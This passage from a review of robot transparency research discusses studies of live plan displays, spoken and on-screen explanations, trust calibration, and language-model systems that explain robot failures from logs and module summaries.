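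### A robot that talks, and a robot seen through a phone

A screen only helps people who are looking at it, so Wortham and Rogers (2017), in *The Muttering Robot*, had a robot announce its choice of behaviour aloud. In their initial experiments, the speech significantly improved people's understanding, by about as much as the visual display had. It had no significant effect on their emotional response, though it may have made their feelings about the robot slightly more positive. A planner that runs several cycles a second selects steps faster than the robot can announce them, so speech has to leave out even more than a screen does.

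Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, points out that speech also has a risk. People who watched a talking robot on video were much more likely to report that they understood it, and the thesis suggests that a talking robot might deceive people more easily than a silent one. The thesis extended the experiments to larger, international samples recruited online and confirmed that both the display and the speech help. But average accuracy did not exceed 59% in any of its experiments, which is equivalent to 3.52 out of 6.

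Wortham also put a simple bee-like cover on the robot. Observers rated the covered robot as more intelligent and more likeable, although it behaved almost exactly as before. They also understood it better, perhaps because they looked at it more closely. However, the cover drew their attention away from the display and the speech, which then added less to their understanding. Many home robots have a friendly shape, so a display might help less on them than it did on R5, which had exposed wires.

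The phone version, ABOD3-AR, removes the need for a separate monitor. Another paper titled *Improving Robot Transparency* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works. The user points a phone's camera at R5 and draws a rectangle around it. The software follows the robot from frame to frame and draws the plan beside it. The server replaces each element's number with its name and filters out low-level reports before sending the rest to the phone. Because the screen is small, the app shows only the upper levels of the plan by default. Tapping an element opens the branch below it and hides the rest.

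Rotsidis and colleagues had 45 people watch R5 for at least three minutes, some with the app and some without. Most had no science or engineering background. The group with the app rated the robot as more alive (3.27 against 2.39 on a scale from 1 to 5), livelier (4.14 against 3.30) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17). (The paper's account of the method and its results label the groups the opposite way round, but the discussion makes clear that the higher ratings came from people with the app.)

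Of the 20 people in each group who answered, 17 with the app and 11 without it said they would trust a robot like R5 in their home. The paper reports p = 0.038 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which is more suitable for such small groups, gives about 0.08 on the same counts. The researchers also made more than a dozen comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the result is at best weak evidence that the app increases trust.

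The study cannot show whether the app improved understanding, because the researchers printed a random selection of the written answers but didn't score them. One app user wrote, correctly, that R5 was exploring and trying to detect humans. Another thought it was occasionally taking pictures, as did someone without the app. Rotsidis and colleagues suggest that people trusted the robot more because the app let them see that it had no recording equipment, but the app user who thought it was taking pictures evidently hadn't seen this.

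### Whether a display makes a robot seem less alive

Wortham and colleagues had expected people who saw the display to describe the robot less as if it had a mind. In the video study, however, more people thought R5 was thinking with the display (65%) than without it (36%). The researchers suggest that viewers were surprised by how many steps it takes to move around a pen. The effect was only just significant (p = 0.050), and it was much smaller and not significant when people saw the robot in person. With the phone app, about half of each group thought R5 was thinking. Ratings for "alive" and "lively" did rise with the app, possibly because the display shows the planner running even when the robot is standing still.

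The results of a later pilot study are consistent with this. *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues, 2024) found preliminary signs that people interacting with Pepper, a humanoid robot, attributed more agency to it when it displayed its goals.

These results matter for the display that Buxton, Kerdegari and colleagues (2019) present in *A window into the robot ‘mind’*. They built it for MiRo, an animal-like robot whose control system is a simplified model of a mammal's brain, and hope it will, among other things, refute the belief that MiRo is conscious. A diagram of boxes and arrows shows live data on MiRo's choice of action, attention, body clock and mood, and users can click on many of the plots for more detail. Buxton and colleagues left user testing for later. The experiments with R5 give some reason to doubt that seeing a "mood" change on screen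 would make people think of MiRo as more of a machine.

MiRo's display has one advantage over a simple highlight, because it shows how strongly the robot's inputs favour each possible action as well as which the robot selects. On the hallway robot, a similar display could show that the inputs had favoured "wait for person" only slightly more than "keep driving", which would suggest that the robot had mistaken a coat for a person.

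### iCub and its active modules

Bečková and colleagues built a display for iCub, a humanoid robot with many more parts working together than R5, which has one planner and six drives. iCub takes part in conversations between several people and has to work out whom each speaker is addressing. Separate modules detect sound, transcribe speech, find faces, estimate the addressee, store people's locations, compose replies and move the head. Another module, Self-Monitoring, activates some of the others when they are needed and sends the display a list of the active ones.

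A 50-inch screen behind the robot shows five things at once:

- a diagram of the modules, with the active ones highlighted;
- where the robot remembers people to be, and who is speaking;
- the camera image, with a box around each face;
- a map of which parts of the speaker's face the addressee module is using;
- the speaker's face and body pose, each drawn larger or smaller according to its influence on the estimate.

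iCub also explains itself in words and with its face. After someone speaks, it can say whether the beginning, middle or end of the utterance influenced its estimate most. Its mouth smiles when its confidence is above 80%, and its eyebrows move to suggest the direction of the person it thinks the speaker is addressing.

Bečková and colleagues showed a video of such conversations to 60 people without special knowledge of robots, who rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 7.

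| Explanation | Satisfaction | Usefulness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | 5.26 | 5.04 | 2.80 |
| Facial | 4.30 | 4.38 | 2.63 |
| On the screen | 5.03 | 4.74 | 3.28 |

Participants were significantly more satisfied with speech and the screen than with the facial signals. They also found speech more useful, and the screen more intrusive, than the facial signals. The other differences could be due to chance. No participant mentioned the map of the speaker's face in the written comments, perhaps because it was hard to interpret.

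The study measured what people liked. Every participant saw all three kinds of explanation in the same video, and there was no comparison without them, so the study can't show that any of them improved understanding. A high rating doesn't guarantee better understanding. In *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (2021), a live display of another robot's architecture produced no measurable gain in knowledge.

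Some of iCub's explanations also contain less information than they appear to. The addressee module gives the face and the pose a weight each, and the two weights always add up to 1. Both averaged 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.04, so the two pictures on the screen would nearly always be about the same size. The spoken explanations depend on how the module weights the frames of an utterance. iCub mentions a part of the utterance only if the average weight there exceeds

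$$\frac{1}{k} + \theta$$

where $k$ is the number of frames and $\theta$ is a threshold. Bečková and colleagues found that the explanations matched people's expectations when $\theta$ was above 0.02. With ten frames, that means a weight of just over 12% per frame, compared with 10% if every frame counted equally. A listener who hears that the end of a sentence influenced the robot most would probably imagine a much bigger difference.

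The list of active modules also doesn't show which module's output prevailed. In a test with 122 utterances, the addressee module's final estimate was wrong 24 times. The memory module corrected seven of these errors, for example when the estimate pointed to the left but nobody was there. The diagram would show both modules lit whether or not the correction took place. In its spoken explanations, however, iCub can say that it has changed its estimate.

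### What a display has to leave out

Wortham and colleagues hid most of R5's plan and displayed mainly the drives. This works well for R5 because only one drive is active in each cycle, so a viewer only has to find the highlighted box among six. The hallway robot's six modules all run at the same time, so a diagram that highlighted active modules would highlight all six whether the robot was making a normal trip or standing still.

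Showing the condition of each module would be more informative, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If each module can be either working or stuck, six modules have $2^6 = 64$ combinations, compared with R5's six possible drives. A display for Autoware, the self-driving package with 209 nodes, would need a screen full of boxes. A designer could instead display only the module that is keeping the robot still, but the software would first have to identify that module, which is the problem that engineers struggle with when they trace a failure. Instinct avoids this problem because one planner selects every behaviour and can report its choice.

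The load on the network depends more on what the display shows than on the number of modules. iCub's camera produces 30 colour images a second, each 640 by 480 pixels. At three bytes per pixel and without compression, that is

$$640 \times 480 \times 3 \times 30 \approx 27.6 \text{ million bytes per second}$$

By comparison, a thousand 30-byte text reports a second (invented numbers) would take up 30,000 bytes each second. Bečková and colleagues report that iCub's screen sometimes flickered because the network was saturated. The modules exchanged data over the same network, and this sometimes slowed the system down. A display with many images could therefore make a robot less reliable by delaying the messages it needs to act.

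Even a small display can cause trouble if people respond to it. *Public speech recognition transcripts as a configuring parameter* (2025) examines conversations with a robot whose tablet showed what its speech recognition had heard. People sometimes reacted to the text on the tablet, and the robot couldn't make sense of these remarks because its conversation software didn't take the displayed text into account. If the hallway robot's screen showed that it had heard the word "stop", its owner might well answer "that was the television". The robot would need to understand this as a correction to reply sensibly. The paper leaves open whether a robot should display information such as the number of people it detects or its confidence in each detection.

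For users, it may be better to list the steps of the task instead of showing the modules. In *SHRIMP* (2026), people gave a robot household tasks such as setting a table. They rated a version that showed the plan as an editable list of basic steps as significantly more transparent than one without the plan (p = 0.026). Nineteen participants said that seeing the steps helped them understand the plan, and some used the list to find where the plan differed from their request. Part of the benefit may have come from being able to edit the plan. A list like this also explains the robot's movements only if the plan controls them, which isn't always true of robots that run on learned models.

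### Whether displays help developers

None of these experiments tested whether a display helps a developer find a fault. The two experiments in 2017 included 25 programmers among 100 participants, but Wortham and colleagues asked the programmers the same questions as everyone else and didn't report their scores separately. The phone app has an option that shows technical users the server's data as it arrives, but its study tested only onlookers. Theodorou presents ABOD3 as a debugging tool, but in 2017 a public test with developers was still planned, as were breakpoints, which pause a program at a chosen step.

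There are good reasons to expect some benefit from a live display. Instinct runs on a small Arduino computer with 8 kilobytes of memory, and Arduino has no debugger, according to Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson. A live report of every plan element therefore gives a developer information that would otherwise be hard to get. Rotsidis and colleagues note that the glow can also show when parts of a plan keep triggering and interrupting each other. The robot that drives back and forth without its cube has this kind of fault. All its actions work, so a list of failed actions would be empty, but a developer would see two branches light up repeatedly.

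The display can't show what happens below the plan. A complex process such as building a map may appear in Instinct's tree as a single action, and that action may still report success if the map is wrong. Similarly, if the heat sensor responds to a radiator, the screen highlights "detect human", which correctly shows the planner's choice but not that the sensor caused the mistake. A developer or user who can see both the screen and the radiator might work it out.

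A display that relies on reports from the software also becomes less useful when the software gets stuck. If a deadlock stopped the hallway robot's task planner, the planner's reports would stop too. An ABOD3-style display would then slowly dim, just as it does for parts of a plan that the robot doesn't currently need.

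## Whether understanding the robot improves its use and users' trust

People who watched R5 with its plan on a screen understood it better than people who watched it without the plan, but they only had to watch. The owner of a home robot also has to phrase commands, stand where the camera can see them, and decide whether to wait for the robot to bring a cup or fetch it themselves. Better understanding might make these tasks easier, but it might also make no difference to how well the owner uses the robot, or lead them to trust a robot that often fails.

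*Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency*, a 2021 study from Bielefeld University and Honda Research Institute Europe, measured both what people knew about a robot and whether they could get it to do a task. The researchers built the robot's control software, FAMILIAR, for the study. It runs on ROS, and they gave up some capability so that people without technical training could follow how the robot chooses its next action.

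### A robot designed to be easy to follow

Person detection normally produces something like the coordinates of a box around each person in the camera image. FAMILIAR reduces this to what it calls a semantic sensor, for example "person visible: yes or no". A behaviour consists of one action, the sensor values it requires (its preconditions), and any behaviours that have to finish first (its predecessors). An interaction protocol groups the behaviours that serve one goal, and each protocol has a priority. The software then selects a behaviour as follows:

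1. It updates the sensors and marks every behaviour whose preconditions and predecessors are satisfied.
2. It stays with the active protocol if that contains a marked behaviour, unless a protocol with a higher priority also has one.
3. Within the protocol, it prefers a behaviour that follows on from the one that ran last.
4. It runs that behaviour, and no other behaviour at the same time.

The restriction to one behaviour at a time would handicap many robots. But a screen then has to highlight only one box, which made R5's plan easy to display.

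Participants worked online with a simulated robot in an unfurnished flat and had to teach it three areas, such as the kitchen. For each area, they moved an avatar to where the robot could detect it and typed a command with the area's name. The robot then followed the avatar to the area, but it stored its position under that name only after participants typed another command on arrival.

All 81 participants first watched an eight-minute video about the architecture. About half then followed a tutorial in which they programmed the behaviours for the task by filling in a form, while the others watched a second video about the same steps. During the task, everyone saw a diagram of the robot's sensors and behaviours on the screen. For about half of each group, the diagram updated live, showing the current sensor values, colouring each precondition green or red, and enlarging the running behaviour.

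| Group | Correct answers about behaviours | Taught all three areas |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (baseline) | 35% | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Live display | 45% | 17 of 21 (81%) |
| Programming | 70% | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Programming and live display | 58% | 12 of 20 (60%) |

Programming the robot improved people's knowledge of it. The two programming groups scored higher on the whole test (p = 0.006), mainly because they knew more about behaviours, but they were no better at the task. With the live display, there was no measurable gain in knowledge, but the success rate was the highest.

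The display group's 81% success rate is weak evidence that the display helped. At the baseline rate, about 14 of the group's 21 members would have finished instead of 17, a difference of three people. The paper doesn't test this difference, but Fisher's exact test on the counts gives p of about 0.31. Among the people who also programmed the robot, the display made no difference.

The failure of programming to raise success is hard to interpret too, because of the time limit. Participants had thirty minutes, and some in the programming groups used up most or all of it on the form. Of the 27 people who failed, 18 never taught the robot a single area, and 14 of these were in the programming groups. Leaving out everyone who taught nothing, 24 of 26 programmers succeeded, compared with 30 of 37 others. That comparison flatters programming, since it drops the people who found the form hardest,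 but it suggests that the form was the obstacle and the knowledge did no harm. (The programmers also rated the system as significantly less usable.)

### Whether knowledge caused the success

People who completed the task knew more about the architecture than people who didn't (p = 0.027), especially about behaviours, preconditions and the order in which things happen. The researchers conclude that knowledge improves the interaction and even makes success possible.

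This is a correlation, and it is weaker evidence that knowledge helps because participants answered the questions after the task. Someone who had taught three areas had watched the robot complete the whole sequence three times, while someone who got stuck at the first command had never seen most of it. Success may therefore have produced the knowledge. People who are quick with unfamiliar software would also tend to do well on both the task and the questions. Randomly assigned programming raised knowledge but not success, although the time limit makes this a poor test.

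Scores were also low. The baseline group scored 39% on the whole test after watching a video that contained every answer. Guessing would give about 33%, because each question offered three statements and only one was correct.

The display helped people even though they learned little from it. The researchers suspect that their questions missed some of what people had learned. Users also may not need to learn anything lasting. If the icon for "person visible" is red, the user can move the avatar closer and then forget about it, much as a driver can act on a fuel gauge without knowing how the engine works. There is weak evidence for this in how often people who completed the task moved out of the robot's sight, which averaged 6.7 times with the live display and 9.2 times without it (p = 0.068).

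Many of the people who failed had treated the robot as a chatbot, typing free-form messages and expecting it to answer, although a button beside the text box listed the commands it understood. The researchers blame their own interface, which they had modelled on WhatsApp to make it feel familiar. People who saw the robot as more human-like were also less likely to succeed, but the paper gives the p-value for this as 0.0158 in one place and 0.0518 in another, so it is unclear whether the result is statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

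### Explanation before, display during

An earlier experiment by the same group helps explain why the display might have worked here. Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020), in *Why robots should be technical*, showed 122 people videos in which a person tries to teach a robot the name of an object and fails. In one video, the person doesn't turn the marker on the cup towards the robot's camera. In another, they say "It is a cup", but the robot can process only "This is a cup". In the last, they give the name before they show the object, which the robot's state machine doesn't allow. Each time, the robot apologises that something went wrong and stops.

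Some participants had seen an instruction video about the robot's parts, some saw live displays of its camera image, speech recognition and current state, some got both, and some got neither. Across the three videos combined, neither instruction alone nor the displays alone significantly improved people's explanations of the error. People who got both gave clearly better explanations than every other group (p = 0.0002 compared with those who got neither). People need the displays to see what the robot is doing at the moment, and the instruction to know what the icons stand for.

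Everyone in the FAMILIAR study had watched the instruction video, so its display group had both the video and the display, the combination that worked in 2020. This makes the 81% figure somewhat more believable. It also suggests that a status screen may do very little for users who have had no introduction to the robot.

The kind of fault also mattered, as people explained the hidden marker far more often than the wrong phrase or the wrong order. Most people have scanned a QR code, and the mistake was visible in the video, but nothing about a robot's appearance suggests that it has a state machine. FAMILIAR's designers avoided state machines for this reason. The hallway robot's owner would probably cope with the message "my camera is covered" but struggle with "navigation is waiting for a transform", even if the screen displayed both correctly.

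### Showing the goal or everything the robot believes

The clearest evidence that information can change how well a person and a robot work together comes from robot arms that share control with their user. In Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, 25 people steered an arm with a joystick while the software guessed which object they wanted and helped them towards it. The arm's movement $u$ is a blend of the user's command $u_h$ and the robot's own $u_r$:

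$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_h + \alpha\,u_r$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the robot's confidence in its guess. In an invented example, the user pushes left towards a bottle at 10 centimetres per second, the robot steers right towards the mustard at the same speed, and $\alpha$ is 0.6. The arm then moves right at 2 centimetres per second. The joystick seems broken to the user, who can't see the guess that caused the movement.

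Belsare and colleagues kept the software the same and varied what people could see or hear of this guess. A sparse display drew one box around the object the robot was heading for. A rich display drew a box around every candidate, with a confidence score and a colour from red to green. Each display also had a spoken version. In the two remaining conditions, the robot helped without giving feedback, or participants controlled it by joystick with no help. Participants used all six to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling on a cluttered table.

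All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time during which the robot's guess matched the object the person was supposed to fetch, and reduced how often the guess changed. The guessing software was identical, so people must have steered differently with the joystick. They presumably corrected the robot early and clearly when they could see it had picked the wrong object, and left it alone when it had picked the right one. Transparency here improved the robot's performance as well as people's opinion of it.

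The four kinds of feedback did not differ significantly on either measure. A box around one object was enough, and showing the full spread of the robot's beliefs added no measurable benefit. The feedback improved coordination, but the paper doesn't report whether people finished faster or dropped fewer objects, so its effect on task performance is unknown. Most participants were young people from a university campus, and someone who depends on such an arm every day might make more use of the extra numbers.

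People's preferences were less tidy:

| Preferred version | Shelving | Sorting on a cluttered table |
|---|---|---|
| Rich display | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse display | 24% | 48% |
| Sparse speech | 12% | 16% |
| Rich speech | 0% | 8% |
| Help without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Joystick alone | 4% | 8% |

On the simpler task, most people liked seeing the confidence scores, and one of them said the numbers helped them understand the robot's thinking. On the cluttered table, the same person didn't look at the scores. This is a problem for designers, because a cluttered scene is where the robot is most likely to confuse two objects and where its second choice would be most useful to know.

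Spoken detail did worst. Rich speech mentioned only candidates with a confidence above 40%, so if the scores add up to 100%, it can never have named more than two objects at a time. Even that was too much for people who were also steering. People can glance at a box on a screen when it suits them, but they can't choose when the robot speaks, and it speaks again whenever its guess changes.

For the hallway robot, this suggests a screen that shows the current goal and what is delaying it, with the rest behind a button. The screen could reasonably show the alternatives only when the top two are close, though Belsare and colleagues didn't test this.

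### News of a robot in another room

The hallway robot's owner also can't see it from the living room. Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026), in *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, studied this situation with two real robots. A Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, fetched water, snacks or fruit from a separate room, while a Pepper humanoid stayed with the participant and took the request. Thirty people each tried two versions. In the silent version, the Stretch dealt with its own failures, and the participant heard about them only if the whole task failed. In the informed version, Pepper announced each stage, such as navigating, searching or grasping, and showed the progress on its tablet.

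| | Silent | Informed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful deliveries | 86.7% | 90.0% | 0.754 |
| Time to start the task | 33 s | 50 s | < 0.001 |
| Time to carry it out | 163 s | 137 s | 0.016 |
| Total time | 196 s | 187 s | 0.271 |
| Grasp attempts | 2.20 | 1.78 | 0.134 |
| Attention on the task | 15.8% | 84.6% | < 0.001 |
| Dependability, from 1 to 5 | 3.36 | 4.18 | < 0.001 |

The Stretch used the same navigation, grasping and recovery algorithms in both versions and delivered about equally often, 26 out of 30 times in one and 27 in the other. Yet people rated the informed version as much more dependable, and 83% preferred it, so perceived reliability changed without a matching change in actual reliability.

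The cause of this change is less clear, because the two versions differed in more than the information they gave. When a grasp failed in the informed version, Pepper reported the problem and asked whether the robot should try again, and the Stretch waited for approval. In the silent version, the Stretch tried again without asking. Participants therefore had more control in the informed version, as well as more information. The questionnaire can't separate these two effects, because its definition of dependability combines perceived reliability with a sense of control. A version with announcements but no approval step, or one with an approval step but few announcements, would have separated them.

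In the informed version, the robot also needed fewer attempts and was 25 seconds faster once it had started, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the unpredictability of grasping. The smoother trip may explain some of the higher rating, but it is unlikely to explain all of it because the total time hardly changed.

People spent roughly 116 seconds attending to the task in the informed version, compared with 26 in the silent one. Zhao and colleagues treat this increase as a benefit, and it is one for a person who has to approve a retry. But someone who sends a robot for a cup so that they can keep reading might not consider it an improvement. The study compared full announcements with almost none, so it can't show whether announcing only problems would have earned the same ratings while taking much less of the user's time.

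### What it would take to measure calibrated trust

Higher trust ratings are an improvement only if the robot is reliable enough to justify them. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (2018) points out that people who trust a robot too little won't hand tasks over to it, however capable it is. People who trust it too much will give it tasks it can't do safely, such as carrying hot soup past a toddler. A single rating can't establish that trust is calibrated, because calibrated trust rises and falls with the robot's actual reliability. A trust score of 5.5 out of 7 may be too high for one robot and too low for another.

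A better measure is what people choose to do. Suppose that before each trip the owner decides whether to send the robot or go themselves, and the researchers send the robot anyway to find out whether it would have succeeded. The owner's ability to tell good trips from bad ones is then

$$D = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{robot would succeed}) - P(\text{rely} \mid \text{robot would fail})$$

$D$ is 1 for an owner who always chooses correctly and 0 for one who relies on the robot equally often either way.

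In an invented example with three owners, the first has no display and relies on the robot for 70% of trips, whether it would succeed or fail ($D = 0$). The second has a display that always reports that things are going well, and relies on the robot for 90% of trips, whether it would succeed or fail ($D = 0$). The third has a display that warns of trouble, and relies on the robot for 95% of the trips on which it would succeed and 30% of those on which it would fail ($D = 0.65$). An owner chooses wrongly by sending the robot when it would fail or by going in person when it would have succeeded.

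| | Good robot (succeeds on 80 of 100 trips): relies on it | Wrong choices | Poor robot (succeeds on 40 of 100): relies on it | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 70% | 38 | 70% | 54 |
| Cheerful display | 90% | 26 | 90% | 58 |
| Warning display | 82% | 10 | 56% | 20 |

The cheerful display produces the highest average trust with both robots. With the good robot, it also improves the owner's choices by reducing some undeserved suspicion, but with the poor robot it makes them worse. The warning display leads to by far the fewest wrong choices with both robots, and with the poor robot it does so by lowering trust below its level with no display. A study that measured only whether trust increased would therefore wrongly rank the cheerful display above the warning display.

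### Whether any of these studies measured it

Belsare and colleagues asked only whether feedback increased trust, as they had predicted. They found a significant increase in one case out of eight, for the sparse display in the sorting task (from 4.56 to 5.52 on a scale from 1 to 7), and describe this as feedback failing to increase trust uniformly. But nobody knows whether 4.56 was too low to begin with, so the other seven cases aren't necessarily failures. A better analysis would need the logs, which record at every moment whether the robot's guess was right, but participants rated their trust only once per version rather than once per guess.

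In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the robot succeeded about equally often in both versions. This helps isolate the effect of information but is poorly suited to testing whether users' trust matches the robot's reliability. They don't report whether the few people whose delivery failed rated the robot lower, and they leave trust calibration to future work. Neither Bielefeld study measured trust, and apparently neither did the 2024 pilot study with Pepper by Mellmann and colleagues, who asked about the robot's intelligence, agency and human likeness. They tentatively found that people credit a robot with more agency when it displays its goals. This is relevant because in both Bielefeld studies, people who saw the robot as more human-like tended to do worse, so a display that strengthens this impression could cancel some of its own benefit.

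By contrast, *Here's Looking at You, Robot* (2023) found that when people debated a moral dilemma with a robot, extra information on a screen made the robot seem more competent, but no warmer and no more like a being with a mind. Perceived competence is close to perceived reliability, and the screen raised it here as it did in the fetching study.

*The Journey or the Destination* (2025) comes closest to testing this, because it varied both the robot's explanation and the outcome. In a virtual military mission, 82 people learned how their robot was supposed to reach the goal, and then the robot left the planned route. It either explained the deviation or didn't, and the outcome was either better or worse than the original plan would have given. Trust fell when the robot deviated without an explanation but stayed stable when it gave one, and people reported no extra workload from the explanation.

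This suggests that the hallway robot's owner need not lose trust in it after an odd pause or detour if the robot explains itself at the time. When the detour was sensible, the explanation keeps trust better calibrated, since an unexplained detour would have lowered it for no good reason.

But the outcome affected trust in the same way whether or not the robot had explained itself. Explaining the detour seems to have helped trust about as much when the detour ended badly as when it succeeded. If explanations helped people tell good decisions from bad ones, we would expect them to help the successful robot more. This isn't conclusive, because a sound decision can turn out badly and one mission is very little evidence of how reliable a robot is. A sensible participant might have kept trusting a robot that had a good reason and bad luck. To test whether explanations help people judge a robot's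 decisions, the researchers would have needed a robot that sometimes gives a poor reason.

People adjust their trust when a robot's mistakes are obvious. humanoid.guide's *Pepper study finds expressive errors erode humanoid robot trust* describes an experiment in which 50 people made joint decisions with Pepper, which gave sound advice in some interactions and interrupted or made illogical suggestions in others. The errors reduced people's trust and the robot's influence on their decisions. The researchers varied the robot's performance and recorded people's behavior, as a test of trust calibration requires, but they didn't vary how much people could see of the robot's workings.

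| Study | Varied the information | Varied how well the robot did | Measured trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMILIAR | Yes | No | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes, together with control | No | Dependability rating |
| Belsare and colleagues | Yes | No | Trust rating |
| *The Journey or the Destination* | Yes | Yes, one outcome each | Trust rating |
| Pepper's errors | No | Yes | Trust rating, and whether people followed its advice |

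None of these studies shows that a display or an explanation makes people better at judging when to rely on a robot. Theodorou and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in support of that idea, but its results were less encouraging. People who saw an automated aid make mistakes came to distrust even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes raised their trust in it and reliance on it, even when the aid didn't deserve that trust.

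There is also some reason to worry that a robot's openness can make up for poor performance in people's eyes. Hindemith and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Hamacher and colleagues in which people preferred a robot that reported its state, even though it failed at some point, over a silent one that worked reliably. Preferring a robot isn't the same as trusting it, and it can be reasonable to prefer a helper who admits a mistake. A manufacturer could still conclude that it is cheaper to build a robot that reports its state than one that works reliably.

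### When a display should lower trust

An accurate display should lower users' trust if the robot is worse than they believe, which is likely when it recovers from failures silently. In the silent version of the fetching task, the Stretch needed 2.2 grasp attempts on average, but its user saw only a bottle arrive. That user might well send it for a wine glass next. A user who had heard about the failed grasps would have good reason not to, even though both users received their bottle. Hearing about the failed grasps should not change that user's trust in the robot's driving.

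Trust should also fall temporarily when the robot is unsure. If its confidence is 45% for the bottle and 42% for the mustard, the person at the joystick should be ready to take over. If its confidence rises to 95% a minute later, they can rely on it more. A display that raises trust equally at both moments has failed, regardless of how users answer a questionnaire afterwards. Similarly, an owner who can see that localisation has become uncertain because the furniture has moved should expect more failed trips until somebody makes a new map.

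Sometimes users have reason to distrust the robot's display. If the screen reads "going to the kitchen" while the robot drives into the bathroom, the owner has learned that the text doesn't control the wheels and should give it less weight next time. If a robot's model can act against its displayed plan, it may be right to give the text less weight from the start.

A screen that explains a planned pause should raise trust, because an owner who mistakes Nav2's five-second wait for a fault trusts the robot too little. To test a screen on the hallway robot, researchers could mix ordinary trips that include such pauses with trips on which they had disturbed localisation, and ask the owner before each trip whether to send the robot. A good screen would make the owner more willing to send it on the ordinary trips and less willing on the disturbed ones, so the owner's average willingness over all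 trips might not change.

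## Systems that answer questions about what the robot did

Instead of watching a live display, the owner in the living room may prefer to ask the hallway robot "Why did you stop?" and get a one-sentence answer. To produce it, software has to find the cause of the stop in data from six modules and describe it in words a person without technical training can follow.

Most systems that try to answer questions about a robot's actions use a language model, and they follow one of three designs. The simplest gives one model all of the robot's logs. RACCOON, a system from the German Aerospace Center, gives the model only the data from the modules that the question concerns. HEXAR has a separate explainer for each module and a selector that picks among them.

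### Answers from recordings and logs

An earlier system, *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023), worked mainly from what the robot saw and heard. It summarised each failed task at three levels. The most detailed level lists the objects in view, their positions relative to one another, and any sounds. The middle level keeps only the moments when something changed, and the top level keeps only the situation at the end of each subgoal, such as "pick up pot".

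A language model starts at the top level and checks the subgoals in order. In one example, where a robot had to boil water, the model finds that after 44 seconds the pot should have been on the burner but wasn't. It then reads the middle level up to that moment. Something fell at 36 seconds, and the gripper was empty afterwards, so the model answers that the robot dropped the pot on the way. If every subgoal succeeded but the task still failed, the model looks for a mistake in the plan, such as putting the pot on one burner and switching on another.

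In simulation, where REFLECT had perfect object recognition, human evaluators accepted 88.4% of its explanations of failed actions and 84.2% of its explanations of faulty plans. With a real arm, the figures were 68.8% and 78.6%, but these come from only 30 failures and are consistent with 11 of 16 and 11 of 14. Without sound, the real-arm figure for failed actions fell to 50%. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) had to test REFLECT without sound because the robot had no microphone.

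REFLECT has information about the plan and the scene but little about the robot's modules. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is less effective for failures of low-level control. On the hallway robot, it could report that the robot never reached the kitchen, but not that the localisation module had estimated the robot's position as inside a wall.

The robot's logs are more likely to contain that information. *Explaining Autonomy* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches the logs for entries related to the question and gives them to a language model, a technique called retrieval. According to Love and colleagues, the system is meant for any robot that runs ROS 2, but its developers tested it only on navigation. *Explaining Robot Failures in ROS using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Scheltinga and Pek, 2024) reports that models that read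 logs often don't give consistently good answers, and investigates whether further training helps.

A better model would not solve the whole problem, because it can only read what developers chose to log. In the deadlock between the task planner and navigation, for example, the navigation log shows a correctly handled request, and the planner's log just stops.

### Data from the relevant modules only

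RACCOON's developers tested it on EDAN, a wheelchair with a robot arm. Suppose the user asks whether EDAN can locate the microwave, which is in the camera image but which EDAN's object locator has missed. A vision-language model given the image answers yes, but EDAN can't do anything with a microwave it hasn't located. RACCOON gives the answer the user needs, that EDAN is unable to locate a microwave.

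*Grounding Embodied Question-Answering with State Summaries from Existing Robot Modules*, by Bustamante, Knauer and colleagues, describes a system that answers questions using short texts from the robot's modules. Software converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with 322 example questions, each labelled with a category. Most categories stand for a module that can answer the question. The system selects up to three categories, and each selected module supplies a text about its current state, such as a list of the objects it has located. A language model then answers from these texts. In a test on the example questions, the selection included the right category 93.5% of the time.

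On 63 questions about two scenes, 92.1% of RACCOON's answers matched the robot's internal state, compared with 31.7% for a vision-language model given only the camera image. The comparison is rather one-sided because answers were graded against that internal state, which the vision-language model could not access.

A fairer comparison kept RACCOON's language model but gave it the summaries from all ten categories. The mean time per answer rose from 3.99 to 9.35 seconds, and fewer answers were true. With selection, all 12 answers in this part of the test were true. One of the researchers did all the marking, and Bustamante and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also suspect that their prompt or the compressed model made the version with all the summaries look worse than necessary. *RACCOON* (Bustamante Gomez, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) is a later, peer-reviewed account of the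 system.

### A separate explainer for each module

In RACCOON, one language model still writes every answer. HEXAR also divides up the explaining. Love and colleagues built it as an addition to a robot's existing software, and it works as follows:

1. While the robot runs, its modules produce events, such as log entries and reports that a skill has succeeded or failed. Each explainer receives only the events it needs. In ROS, it can be a node that subscribes to the relevant topics.
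2. The user asks a question, $q$.
3. The selector looks up the robot's latest plan. If a skill in the plan failed, it picks the explainer for that skill, and if the plan itself was invalid, it picks the planner's explainer. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.
4. The selector passes on the context, $C$, which consists of the task, the list of skills with their results, whether the plan was valid, and the period in which the task ran.
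5. The chosen explainer, $e$, produces the answer $x = f_e(q, C)$, where $f_e$ can be any method of explanation.

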